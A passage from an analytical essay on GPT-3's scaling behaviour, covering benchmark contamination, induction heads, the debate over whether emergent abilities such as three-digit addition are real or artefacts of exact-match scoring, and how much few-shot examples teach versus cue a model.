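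Few-shot scores on WiC stayed between 49.8% and 55.3% at all eight sizes, and GPT-3 got 49.4% on the official test, although the researchers had tried several phrasings. Results on RACE, a set of English exam questions for school pupils, were nearly as discouraging. Few-shot accuracy on its high-school part rose from 34.3% for the smallest model to 46.8% for the largest, or about 4 points per tenfold increase in size, while the best fine-tuned system scored 90.0%. At that rate, closing the gap would take about eleven more tenfold increases.

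In a reply to nostalgebraist, a commenter called dxu argued that a flat curve up to 175 billion parameters doesn't prove that a larger model would fail too, since on several tasks every smaller model had failed and the largest had succeeded. dxu also saw the variation between tasks as a sign of growing generality, because models were succeeding at more and more of them. The point about flat curves is logically sound, but it would be just as true of a task that no language model could ever do, so it doesn't help predict which flat curves will turn upward, or when.

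Another reply, with more evidence behind it, came from a reader who pointed out that Matt Brockman had closed half the gap on WiC by writing better prompts for GPT-3, without fine-tuning. If so, a good part of that flat line reflected the wording of the test. The 1.3-billion-parameter model's failure to translate on request is a similar case. Brown and colleagues had instead suggested that GPT-3 did badly on WiC because a model that reads only from left to right may be poor at comparing two pieces of text, but better prompts wouldn't fix that.

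In a later comment, nostalgebraist acknowledged that people had got much better results by working on their prompts, and that the original paper "put basically no effort" into this, but still stood by most of the critique. The objection holds up well as a description of the published curves. It is less convincing as an account of what the models could do, because a score from one hasty prompt is only a lower limit on ability.

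### GPT-3 at the size of GPT-2

One of the eight models, GPT-3 XL, has 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2's 1.5 billion, so any advantage it has over GPT-2 must come from something other than size. The table below compares the two models on five tasks, using the GPT-3 setting that best matches the kind of prompt GPT-2 received for each task. It also includes the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model, which is less than a quarter the size of GPT-2.

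| Task | GPT-2 (1.5B) | GPT-3 Medium (350M) | GPT-3 XL (1.3B) | GPT-3 (175B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, few-shot | 4.1% | 4.5% | 9.7% | 29.9% |
| French to English, few-shot | 11.5 BLEU | 25.5 | 31.1 | 39.2 |
| English to French, few-shot | 5 BLEU | 14.5 | 21.5 | 32.6 |
| CoQA, zero-shot | 55 F1 | 55.0 | 65.3 | 81.5 |
| Winograd schemas, zero-shot | 70.7% | 72.9% | 76.9% | 88.3% |

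GPT-3 XL beat GPT-2 on all five tasks, and even the 350-million-parameter model matched or beat it. On these tasks, OpenAI's other changes between 2019 and 2020 helped at least as much as a fourfold increase in size.

Most of GPT-3's improvement over GPT-2 in translating between French and English, one of its largest apparent advances, did not come from scale. From French to English, the score rose by 27.7 BLEU, and the GPT-3 model with 1.3 billion parameters had already gained 19.6 of that, or 71%. The corresponding share was 60% for English to French, 39% for CoQA, 35% for the Winograd schemas and 22% for Natural Questions.

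The training text is the obvious reason. OpenAI no longer removed non-English pages, and 7% of the words in GPT-3's data are in other languages. The data was also larger and more varied. Its largest source was 570 GB of pages from the web archive Common Crawl, filtered for quality. GPT-2's entire training set was 40 GB. OpenAI drew about 60% of GPT-3's training text from Common Crawl, 22% from an expanded WebText, 16% from two collections of books and 3% from Wikipedia. Wikipedia was new and probably helped with Natural Questions in particular, because those questions tend to be about fine details found there.

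Prompts and procedures differed too. GPT-3's context window is twice as long, so more examples fit. The number of examples in GPT-2's prompts is unknown, which matters a lot on Natural Questions, where GPT-3 XL answered 4.4% correctly with no examples, 5.4% with one and 9.7% with 64. If GPT-2's prompts contained only a handful, its 4.1% may be nearly as good as GPT-3 XL's score would have been with the same number. The number matters less for French to English, where GPT-3 XL scored 26.3 with a single example pair, more than double GPT-2's result. The way BLEU is calculated can also shift a score by a point or more. A second version of the formula gives GPT-3 XL 32.2 instead of 31.1 for the same translations.

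OpenAI changed all these things together, so we can't tell from the scores how much each one contributed. But the scores do show that comparing GPT-2 directly with GPT-3 overstates the effect of size. The eight GPT-3 models are better evidence of that effect because they shared the same data and prompts.

### Test questions in the training data

Training data taken from much of the public web may include the test questions. Brown and colleagues searched their training data for passages that overlapped with the benchmarks and tried to delete them, but a bug in the filter left some in. By the time they found the bug, retraining the model would have cost too much.

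OpenAI tested whether memorised answers had raised GPT-3's scores. It flagged every test question that shared a run of 13 words with the training data, or that appeared there in full if it was shorter than that, and scored GPT-3 again on the rest. If memorisation had helped, the new score should be lower. On a quarter of the benchmarks more than half the questions were flagged, but most scores hardly changed.

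Many of the matches were harmless. For three reading tests, including SQuAD 2.0, the search flagged over 90% of the questions. The researchers inspected a sample and found that the training data contained the passages but not the questions or answers. In the German translation test, 25% of the sentences had matches, mostly snippets of news in one language with no translation beside them.

Two results looked more suspicious:

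- On PIQA, a test of everyday physical common sense, 29% of the questions had matches, and accuracy was 3 points lower on the rest. A model 25 times smaller showed a similar drop, though it had much less capacity to memorise. The researchers therefore suspected that the flagged questions were simply easier, but they couldn't prove it.
- Of the 273 Winograd schemas, 132 were in the training data, in a different format from the test. Accuracy was 2.6% lower on the clean ones. This is a reason to discount GPT-3 XL's lead over GPT-2 on that test, which was only about 6 points, since leaked answers had barely affected GPT-2's score.

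The team dropped the Children's Book Test, on which GPT-2 had set a record, and four text-prediction tests based on Wikipedia because almost all of their content was in the training data.

Comparing scores on clean and flagged questions can miss memorisation that raises the overall score if the clean questions happen to be easier. Brown and colleagues considered this unlikely because so many of the differences were close to zero. A search for runs of identical words can also miss a question that appears on the web in different wording.

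All eight models were trained on the same contaminated text, so contamination could make scores rise more steeply with model size only if larger models memorised more of it. That is plausible, but there is little sign that it happened. When the researchers counted only the clean questions, they saw no noticeable difference between small and large models in how scores changed.

### How much does earlier text help?

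Benchmark scores are not the only way to measure in-context learning. In any long text, later words are easier to predict than earlier ones, because the model has more to go on. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, used this to define a score that needs no tasks, no examples and no choice of prompt:

in-context learning score = loss on the 500th token − loss on the 50th token

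If a model's loss, averaged over many texts, is 3.2 on the 50th token and 2.8 on the 500th, its score is −0.4. A more negative score means the additional text improves the model's predictions more. The choice of 50 and 500 was fairly arbitrary, but other choices led to the same conclusions.

Once training is well under way, this score is nearly the same in small models as in one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict both tokens better, but by about the same amount. That seems to contradict the finding that few-shot gains grow with size.

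The two results can both be true, because loss is logarithmic. A drop of 0.4 in loss multiplies the probability of the correct token by e^0.4, or about 1.5. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10% without examples, and a large one gives it 50%. The same drop takes the small model to 15% and the large one to 75%. The large model gains 25 points and the small one only 5, though measured by loss they have learned equally much from the context. Ordinary web text is not a list of solved problems, so this may not be what happened on GPT-3's benchmarks. But growing few-shot gains don't by themselves prove that larger models are better learners, because those models may just have started with a higher probability of the right answer.

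However, the score changes a lot during training. Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models as they trained and found that most of this ability appears within a short window early on, marked by a small bump in the training loss. This happened in models of every size they studied, as long as they had more than one layer.

During the same period, the models form what the researchers call induction heads. An attention head is a part of the network that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more probable now. If an article has mentioned "Professor Okonkwo" once, an induction head helps the model predict "Okonkwo" the next time "Professor" appears. This works even for names that weren't in the training data, because the head repeats the pattern whatever the tokens are. It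 takes two heads in different layers, one to record which token came before each position and one to search those records, so one-layer models can't do it.

Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most in-context learning. They have good causal evidence for this in small models. Disabling the heads greatly reduced the in-context learning score, and when they changed the network's design so that the heads formed at a different time, in-context learning improved at that time instead. For large models, the evidence is mainly that the heads and in-context learning appear together, and they call their case preliminary.

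This is a real discontinuity in learning, but it occurs between earlier and later stages of each model's training, not between small and large models. Networks with only two layers go through it, so models far smaller than GPT-2 can learn the basic skill of using a pattern from earlier in the text.

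## Which abilities appeared suddenly, and were the jumps real?

Arithmetic is the clearest case of an ability that appeared suddenly as GPT-3 models got larger. The models with up to 6.7 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit sums right, while the largest model got 80% right. Scores on a word puzzle and two reading tests also jumped, but less sharply. Strict scoring and the lack of any model between 13 and 175 billion parameters make these jumps look sharper than they were, but don't fully explain them. Later models with fewer parameters have passed tests that GPT-3 failed, so the jumps don't mark fixed sizes at which language models gain an ability.

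### The scores that jumped

Most of the jumps are in arithmetic problems and letter puzzles that OpenAI made up. Brown and colleagues generated 2,000 random problems for each of ten kinds of arithmetic, worded like "What is 62 plus 19?", and put 50 solved problems in the prompt. For the letter puzzles, they altered 10,000 common words, for example by putting a random punctuation mark or space between the letters ("p.l!a/n e.t" for "planet"), and put 100 solved puzzles in the prompt. Both kinds of answer counted only if they were exactly right.

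| Few-shot accuracy (%) | 1.3B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 4.5 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| Three-digit addition | 0.6 | 0.9 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 2.9 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
| Removing inserted symbols | 4.2 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| Anagrams (first two and last two letters in place) | 9.9 | 18.9 | 25.6 | 39.7 |
| Reversed words | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
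| ANLI round 3 (guessing: 33) | 36.0 | 33.9 | 34.5 | 40.2 |
| RTE (guessing: 50) | 50.9 | 49.5 | 60.6 | 72.9 |

The largest model also solved about a quarter of four-digit additions and subtractions and almost a tenth of five-digit ones.

Results on the letter puzzles varied more. Anagram scores rose steadily, but no model could unscramble reversed words, and the largest solved only about 44 of the 10,000. GPT-3 processes text as tokens, which average about 0.7 of a word, so its input doesn't directly show how a word is spelled. The puzzle with symbols inserted between letters was the easiest, possibly because the symbols break a word up into single letters.

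ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using questions chosen because existing models got them wrong. On the third and last round, the seven smaller models all scored between 32% and 36%, about the same as guessing. The largest model scored 40.2%, almost halfway from guessing to the best fine-tuned system's 48.3%. The standard error is about 1.2 points, so the rise is probably real. But the largest model scored only 36.8% and 34.0% on the first two rounds.

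On RTE, the simpler test of whether one sentence follows from another, nearly all the improvement with no examples in the prompt had come by 13 billion parameters. In Brown and colleagues' table, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 62.8% in that setting and the largest model scored 63.5%, so their claim that only the largest model did convincingly better than chance is doubtful.

### Had GPT-3 memorised the sums?

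Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for their three-digit arithmetic problems, written with either a plus or minus sign or in words. They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 got about 1,600 of the additions right, so copying those answers can explain very few of its successes. It also often failed to carry a 1, which suggests it was doing some kind of calculation rather than recalling answers from a stored table.

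The check did not cover two-digit sums, where memorisation is more plausible because there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100, compared with a million below 1,000. However, all eight models trained on the same text, so if the largest had memorised a table of two-digit sums, it would be unclear why the 6.7-billion-parameter model, which has ample room for 10,000 short facts, had not.

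### The gap between 13 and 175 billion parameters

Because the last step in size is so long, the fair comparison is again the rise per tenfold increase:

| Points per tenfold increase in size | 6.7B to 13B | 13B to 175B |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 151 | 39 |
| Removing inserted symbols | 57 | 35 |
| Three-digit addition | 26 | 64 |

Two-digit addition and symbol removal therefore rose fastest before the last step. The comparison may understate the last rise in two-digit addition, because the largest model reached the 100% ceiling. If a model with 40 billion parameters would already have got every sum right, accuracy rose by 91 points per tenfold increase in parameters between 13 and 40 billion, which is still slower than before 13 billion. Of the three tasks, only three-digit addition sped up in the last step.

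It's impossible to say how sudden that rise was, because the same two data points fit both a gradual and an abrupt increase. Accuracy may have climbed in a straight line against the logarithm of size, in which case a model with 48 billion parameters would have got about 44% of three-digit sums right. Or it may have stayed near 10% up to 100 billion parameters and then risen sharply.

The results also depend on how many solved examples the prompt contains. The 13-billion-parameter model got 73.0% of two-digit sums right with one example but only 55.5% with 50. For three-digit sums, it got 15.4% with one example and 8.4% with 50. It is not clear why more examples made it worse. With one example, accuracy on two-digit addition rose by 53 percentage points between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and by only 27 from 13 billion to the full 175 billion, so most of the jump happened well before GPT-3's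 full size.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, recommends testing any claimed jump by changing the prompt, removing the solved examples, separating easy questions from hard ones and replacing exact-match accuracy with a continuous score. GPT-3's addition scores jump at some model size under every prompt OpenAI tried, but the size at which they rise fastest depends on the prompt. With no examples, accuracy on two-digit addition went from 2.5% to 15.4% to 76.9% over the three largest models.

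### What exact scoring does to a curve

Suppose an answer has three digits and a model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is then

accuracy = q × q × q = q³

A model that gets half of its digits right would get only one answer in eight right. Working backwards, q is the cube root of the accuracy. This gives the following figures for three-digit addition:

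| Parameters | 125M | 1.3B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answers right (few-shot) | 0.15% | 0.55% | 0.9% | 8.4% | 80.4% |
| Implied accuracy per digit | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.93 |

Measured by accuracy per digit, the step from 13 to 175 billion parameters looks much less dramatic. Accuracy roughly doubled, as it already had between 6.7 and 13 billion. Per tenfold increase in size, it rose by 0.80 in the earlier step and by 0.44 in the last one, so the final acceleration came from the scoring method.

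Accuracy per digit still jumps, but at a smaller model size, between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. From 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters, a 54-fold increase, it rose only from 0.11 to 0.21, and picking digits at random would give 0.10. It then doubled when the model doubled in size to 13 billion.

This toy model is wrong in several ways, the worst being its assumption that GPT-3 gets each digit right equally often whatever the length of the sum. At 93% accuracy per digit, GPT-3 would solve 75% of four-digit sums and 70% of five-digit ones. It actually solved 25.5% and a little under 10%, which implies that per-digit accuracy fell to about 71% and 62%.

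Carrying is one likely reason. Each digit of a sum can depend on all the digits to its right, so one missed carry may make several digits wrong, and mistakes are not independent. The answers also vary in length, since about half of all sums of two numbers below 1,000 have four digits. Using fourth roots for all of them would give 0.31, 0.54 and 0.95 for the last three models, which does not change the general pattern.

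A further difficulty is that GPT-3 may write several digits as a single token, so producing "852" can take one choice among hundreds of tokens instead of three choices among ten digits each. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) cites experiments from 2021 in which the way numbers were split affected how well transformers, the kind of network that GPT-3 is, did even simple arithmetic. It also notes that Meta's Llama 3 always splits numbers into groups of three digits.

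Accuracy per digit is also an all-or-nothing score. A model might give the correct digit a probability of 15% and a wrong digit 35%. If a larger model raises the correct digit to 30% and leaves the wrong one at 35%, it will still write the wrong digit. This improvement lowers the loss but doesn't change the number of correct digits.

### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, made GPT-3's three-digit addition a standard example of a sudden ability. They worked at the AI company Anthropic, and several had worked on GPT-3. They argued that developers can predict a larger model's loss very well, but often can't predict what the model will be able to do.

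Those two facts are compatible because loss is an average over all kinds of text. They compare it to the way seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day. As an invented example, suppose one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and a larger model's loss on those tokens falls from 1.6 to 0.1. The model goes from hardly ever adding correctly to nearly always doing so, but its average loss falls by only 0.0000015, which is too little to notice.

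Ganguli and colleagues gave two more examples. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models from DeepMind's Gopher family with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, where guessing gives 25%. The largest, with 280 billion, scored 60%. The second example, from Google models that write programs, is harder to explain by a gap between the sizes tested. A hundredfold increase in size, up to 68 billion parameters, brought very little improvement, but doubling the size to 138 billion raised the share of programs that solved the problem from 6% to 13%.

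Later the same year, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and popularised the term "emergent abilities". They stressed that extrapolating from smaller models would not have predicted these abilities. They list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging in GPT-3 at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit problems at 175 billion. By that standard, three-digit addition had already emerged in a model that got only 8.4% of sums right, too few to be useful.

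Some studies have since used "emergent" more loosely, for any ability the model wasn't trained for, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out. Almost everything in the GPT-2 paper would qualify, including the tasks on which scores improved smoothly. Brown and colleagues measured the models' answers, not their internal representations, so *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) goes beyond the evidence when it presents GPT-3 as proof that "internal representations cross thresholds".

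### Are the jumps a mirage?

The best-known objection came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the reported jumps come from the way researchers score the answers, and that the models underneath improve smoothly. Their explanation is a more general version of the per-digit calculation. It starts from a loss per token that falls as a power law with the number of parameters N, where c and α are constants and α is negative:

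loss = (N/c)^α

probability that one token is right = e^(−loss)

probability that all L tokens are right ≈ e^(−L × loss)

expected number of wrong tokens ≈ L × (1 − e^(−loss))

Here is an invented family of models whose loss halves with each tenfold increase in size, answering questions with five-token answers:

| Relative size | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per token | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
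| Whole answer right | 0.03% | 2% | 14% | 37% | 61% |
| Wrong tokens per answer | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Counting only fully correct answers would show no progress across the first two model sizes and then a rapid rise, while counting wrong tokens would show improvement from the start that gradually slows.

Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in a different way, by grading only whether the model gives the right option the highest probability. Suppose a question has two options, and four successive models give the right one probabilities of 40%, 49%, 51% and 60%. Their grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1, although the probability rose by only two percentage points between the second model and the third. The Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right option, goes from 0.36 to 0.26 to 0.24 to 0.16.

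Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on GPT-3 by asking it for products of two-digit numbers and sums of four-digit numbers. With exact scoring, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models scored above chance. A small test can miss such low accuracy, since a model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will probably score zero on a hundred questions.

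This part of the study is weaker than it looks because OpenAI's public service offered only four model sizes at the time, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models were from the GPT-3 family, which includes InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. The largest size is 26 times the next largest, and the arithmetic scores rose sharply between those two. With only one point beyond that gap, almost any rise looks smooth. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that tokens are not really independent, though they found that accuracy fell with answer length roughly as their formula predicts.

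GPT-3's original scores on three-digit addition don't fit a single power law very well either. If we treat the per-digit accuracies above as probabilities, the loss per digit fell by about 28% as the models grew 54-fold, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. It then fell by 47% when the models doubled in size. This test is rough, since a digit's accuracy is not the same as its probability, but it suggests that something other than the scoring changed.

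Schaeffer and colleagues have stronger evidence from other models. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models, has 39 main ways of scoring answers. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified there appeared under two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade. Google's LaMDA models had shown jumps on some multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored those tasks using the Brier score. They also created apparent jumps deliberately. In one case, a small image network got steadily better at reproducing pictures as they enlarged it, but it seemed to acquire the ability suddenly when they counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cut-off.

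"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that some of the reported emergent abilities are probably mirages. Its section on limitations states that it has not shown that such abilities are impossible in language models. People who cite the paper often leave out this caveat.

### The replies

Jason Wei, the first author of the paper on emergent abilities, answered the critics in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that some jumps become smooth under another measure, but argues that people often want an exactly correct answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. Partial credit for 37 wouldn't help anyone, and any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary.

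*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also doubts that token edit distance is a sensible measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 1000 and each digit is a token, an answer of 9000 is off by 8,000 but needs only one edit, while 999 is off by 1 but needs four. Smooth improvement on this measure shows that the models' answers increasingly resemble the right ones as strings of symbols, which is not quite the same as getting better at adding.

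Wei's other main argument is about prediction. A smooth measure would be very valuable if researchers could use it to forecast from small models when exact accuracy would take off, but Wei knew of no substantial evidence that they could. Wei and colleagues had found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks was improving in small models whose accuracy was still flat. They could therefore tell that the models were improving, but not when accuracy would start to rise. On one of the six tasks, converting text from a phonetic alphabet, the loss curve also had a large kink.

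The dispute also has a factual core: do jumps survive a continuous measure?

On MMLU, at least, the jump also appears with continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) scored models at many points during training and plotted the results against loss instead of size. Accuracy and two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, all stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, then improved. The paper concluded that continuous measures cannot remove this tipping point, and proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

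This contradicts the idea that a continuous measure always reveals a smooth curve. It is weaker evidence about arithmetic, because a multiple-choice exam tests more than knowledge. A model must also learn to answer with the letter of an option, and until it does, its knowledge of history or law doesn't raise its score.

### One training run per size

OpenAI's scaling curves use only one model of each size. Training involves some chance, because the parameters start from random values and the examples come in a random order, both set by a number called the seed. If the 13-billion-parameter model had an unlucky seed, or the largest model a lucky one, the curve would have a jump that might not appear in a second set of models.

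Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using hundreds of random seeds for each network size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some networks added the longer numbers well, others failed, and few fell in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually with network size.

Someone who trained one network per size could therefore see either a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. The most common result jumped sharply at a certain size, while the average over all seeds rose much more smoothly. The two clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact accuracy with a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer, so the scoring method alone can't have produced them.

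One change with size was abrupt. Networks with one or two layers never managed the longer sums, but at three layers some suddenly did. This minimum was well below the size at which most networks succeeded, so a researcher with a single run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

To see whether language models behave in the same way, Zhao and colleagues took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and replaced the final layers with random values. They then retrained each model 80 times on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When a tenth of the mixture was MMLU, the scores of the model with 0.5 billion parameters fell into two clusters, one close to 0%, because the model didn't give valid answers, and the other at 25% or more. The losses also formed two clusters. The model with 1.5 billion parameters scored around or above chance every time.

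It is uncertain how far this finding applies to GPT-3. Nobody has trained a 175-billion-parameter model hundreds of times, and retraining the last layers of a small model is a limited substitute. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 also got about half of two-digit sums right, which looks more like a partial ability than an all-or-nothing one. Still, the finding is a good reason not to count GPT-3's ten arithmetic tests as ten separate jumps, because all ten scores at each size came from the same training run, and a lucky run could have raised them together.

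### Do the thresholds belong to size?

Different models start to manage three-digit addition at different sizes, so 13 billion parameters is not a general threshold. Wei and colleagues report that, on a BIG-Bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 rose above near-zero scores at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA only at 68 billion.

Training computation predicts when an ability will appear a little better than model size does. DeepMind's Chinchilla is smaller than Gopher but used about the same amount of computation, because it trained on more text. In Wei and colleagues' catalogue, Chinchilla rises above chance on a large set of MMLU subjects at 70 billion parameters, and Gopher does so at 280 billion. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found something similar when it compared 19 models on reasoning problems in Korean.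 Scores stayed near zero up to a certain amount of computation and then rose sharply. The model just above the jump has 14 billion parameters and the one just below it has 32 billion, but the smaller one trained on three times as much text. The paper suggests that the jump may come from errors adding up over several steps, much as in the three-digit example.

A model's abilities depend on more than the amount of computation used to train it. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored close to chance, while a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion scored above it, despite having used less computation than GPT-3. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be responsible, along with design differences such as PaLM's splitting of numbers into single digits.

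Much smaller models have since scored above chance on MMLU, so 175 billion parameters was never a requirement for doing so. In the GPT-3 family, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters scored around or above chance even after Zhao and colleagues had scrambled its last layers and retrained it on a little data, and it had scored higher before that. This doesn't mean that it equals GPT-3 in general, and newer models may have seen far more multiple-choice questions in training.

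The model size at which an ability appears sometimes depends on the prompt. Wei and colleagues' catalogue lists WiC, the word-meaning test that GPT-3 failed, as an ability that emerged in PaLM at 540 billion parameters. But better prompts had reportedly already closed half the gap for GPT-3.

Addition takes very little capacity. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, single-layer networks added numbers of the lengths they had trained on, up to 35 digits, without error, while GPT-3 got fewer than one in ten five-digit sums right. Those networks had trained only on sums, written backwards and with hints marking each digit's place. GPT-3 had to learn addition from whatever sums occurred in its training text, while learning to predict everything else, which may be why it needed so many parameters to add.

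## How much did the examples in the prompt teach the model?

On familiar tasks, GPT-3 used the examples in a few-shot prompt mostly to identify the task and the form of the answer, and learned little from them about how to do the task. The largest models could also learn something new from examples, such as an unfamiliar set of labels, and this ability grew with model size.

How abrupt the change was depends partly on whether the examples taught GPT-3 new skills or only cued skills it had acquired in training. If they only cued skills, part of what was new in 2020 was a better way of drawing them out, and GPT-2 may have had some of the same skills. If they taught new skills, GPT-3 had an ability that smaller models lacked. Few-shot scores alone can't show which happened, because accuracy would rise in both cases.

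### From recognising a task to learning it

Brown and colleagues left the question open and listed it among the limitations. They describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the training text already contained examples just like those in the test. In between, the model recognises a familiar task in a new format, or adapts to one style of a general task such as question answering. At the other end, it learns a skill from scratch. GPT-3's place in this range may vary by task. It must have learned to translate during training, but it could only have learned the meaning of a made-up word like "Gigamuru" from the definition in the prompt.

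LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies the last word of a passage, falls somewhere in between. Nothing in the passage indicates that the next word must end the sentence, so a language model also gives some probability to words that would continue it. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank questions and put solved ones in the prompt. GPT-3's accuracy was 76.2% with no examples, 72.5% with one, and 86.4% with several. The examples can't have taught it much about the stories, but they did show that each answer is exactly one word. A single example was not enough to help. In the smallest model, the few-shot format lowered accuracy by almost 20 points.

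The best case for real learning comes from the letter puzzles that OpenAI made up:

| GPT-3 (175B) accuracy (%) | No examples | 1 example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing inserted symbols | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| Undoing rotated letters ("lyinevitab" for "inevitably") | 3.7 | 21.7 | 37.9 |
| Anagrams (first two and last two letters in place) | 8.9 | 25.9 | 39.7 |

Brown and colleagues argue that GPT-3 seems to learn to solve these puzzles from the prompt. It can rarely solve them without examples, and such artificial puzzles are unlikely to occur in the training text, though the researchers couldn't confirm that.

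The scores don't clearly support this argument. One example raised accuracy on the symbol puzzle from 8% to 45%. A single solved puzzle can show the model what the user wants, but it is hardly enough practice to learn a skill, so most of that gain looks like the model recognizing the task. The other 99 examples added 22 points, which is better evidence of learning, though some of that gain may come from ruling out other readings of the task.

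### Better instructions instead of examples

If examples mainly identify the task, a clearer instruction should work about as well. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, tested this on French-to-English translation, using Babbage and Curie, two of the smaller GPT-3 models OpenAI offered to the public. One prompt had only "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it. Another introduced the sentence as a French phrase that a "masterful French translator" then translates flawlessly.

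| French to English (BLEU) | Babbage | Curie |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| OpenAI's format, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Language names and colons, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Language names and colons, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
| Masterful translator, no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

When the prompt clearly named the two languages, ten examples improved the translations by less than a point. One example made them worse, apparently because the models treated it as the start of a story to continue. Reynolds and McDonell conclude that examples often help a model locate a task it has already learned, and that OpenAI had significantly underestimated what GPT-3 could do zero-shot.

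Reynolds and McDonell report numbers for only one task, which Brown and colleagues already agreed GPT-3 must have learned in training. They also couldn't reproduce OpenAI's published scores, and their best zero-shot results fell short of what OpenAI reported with 64 examples. The size of the gap depends on how large the models were, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Reynolds and McDonell took the models to have 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, but later papers put them at 1.3 and 6.7 billion. The published 64-example scores for those smaller sizes are 32.2 and 36.4, so the best reworded prompts came within 6 and 3 points of those scores.

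A small experiment on sorting numbers supports the same conclusion. In a comment on nostalgebraist's essay *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the user janus reported asking GPT-3 to sort lists of five integers. GPT-3 sorted 28% correctly from a plain description of the task and 50% with ten solved examples. When janus wrote the prompt in the style of Python code and its documentation, with no examples, GPT-3 sorted 76% correctly. The code-style prompt contained no extra information about how to sort, so janus concluded that GPT-3 had learned to sort short lists but often failed to use that skill.

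In reply, nostalgebraist doubted that GPT-3 had any general method of sorting. Many programming tutorials show a short list before and after sorting, and a model trained on enough of them might usually get a short list of small numbers right. That would explain why success depended so much on the wording. But on this view too, GPT-3 got the ability from its training text rather than from the ten examples.

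The exact percentages deserve little weight, as janus doesn't mention how many lists were in the test. The advantage of code-style prompts disappeared when someone later repeated the experiment with davinci-002, a newer OpenAI model. That model sorted five-number lists almost perfectly whatever the prompt. On ten-number lists, it got about 60% right with either a plain description or a code-style prompt, but still did worse with 32 examples, getting only about 25% right.

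### Examples with the wrong answers

Another way to find out what a model takes from its examples is to change their answers. Suppose the task is to classify film reviews, and the prompt contains "A joy from start to finish" and "I walked out halfway". Researchers have tried three replacements for the correct labels. A model that only recognises the task should respond to them very differently from one that only follows the examples:

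| Labels in the prompt | "A joy from start to finish" | "I walked out halfway" | Accuracy if the model only recognises the task | Accuracy if it only follows the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | high | high |
| Random | chosen by chance | chosen by chance | high | about 50% |
| Flipped | negative | positive | high | near 0% |
| Arbitrary | foo | bar | about 50% | high |

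In the first three rows, accuracy means agreement with the true labels. With arbitrary labels, "foo" counts as the right answer for a positive review.

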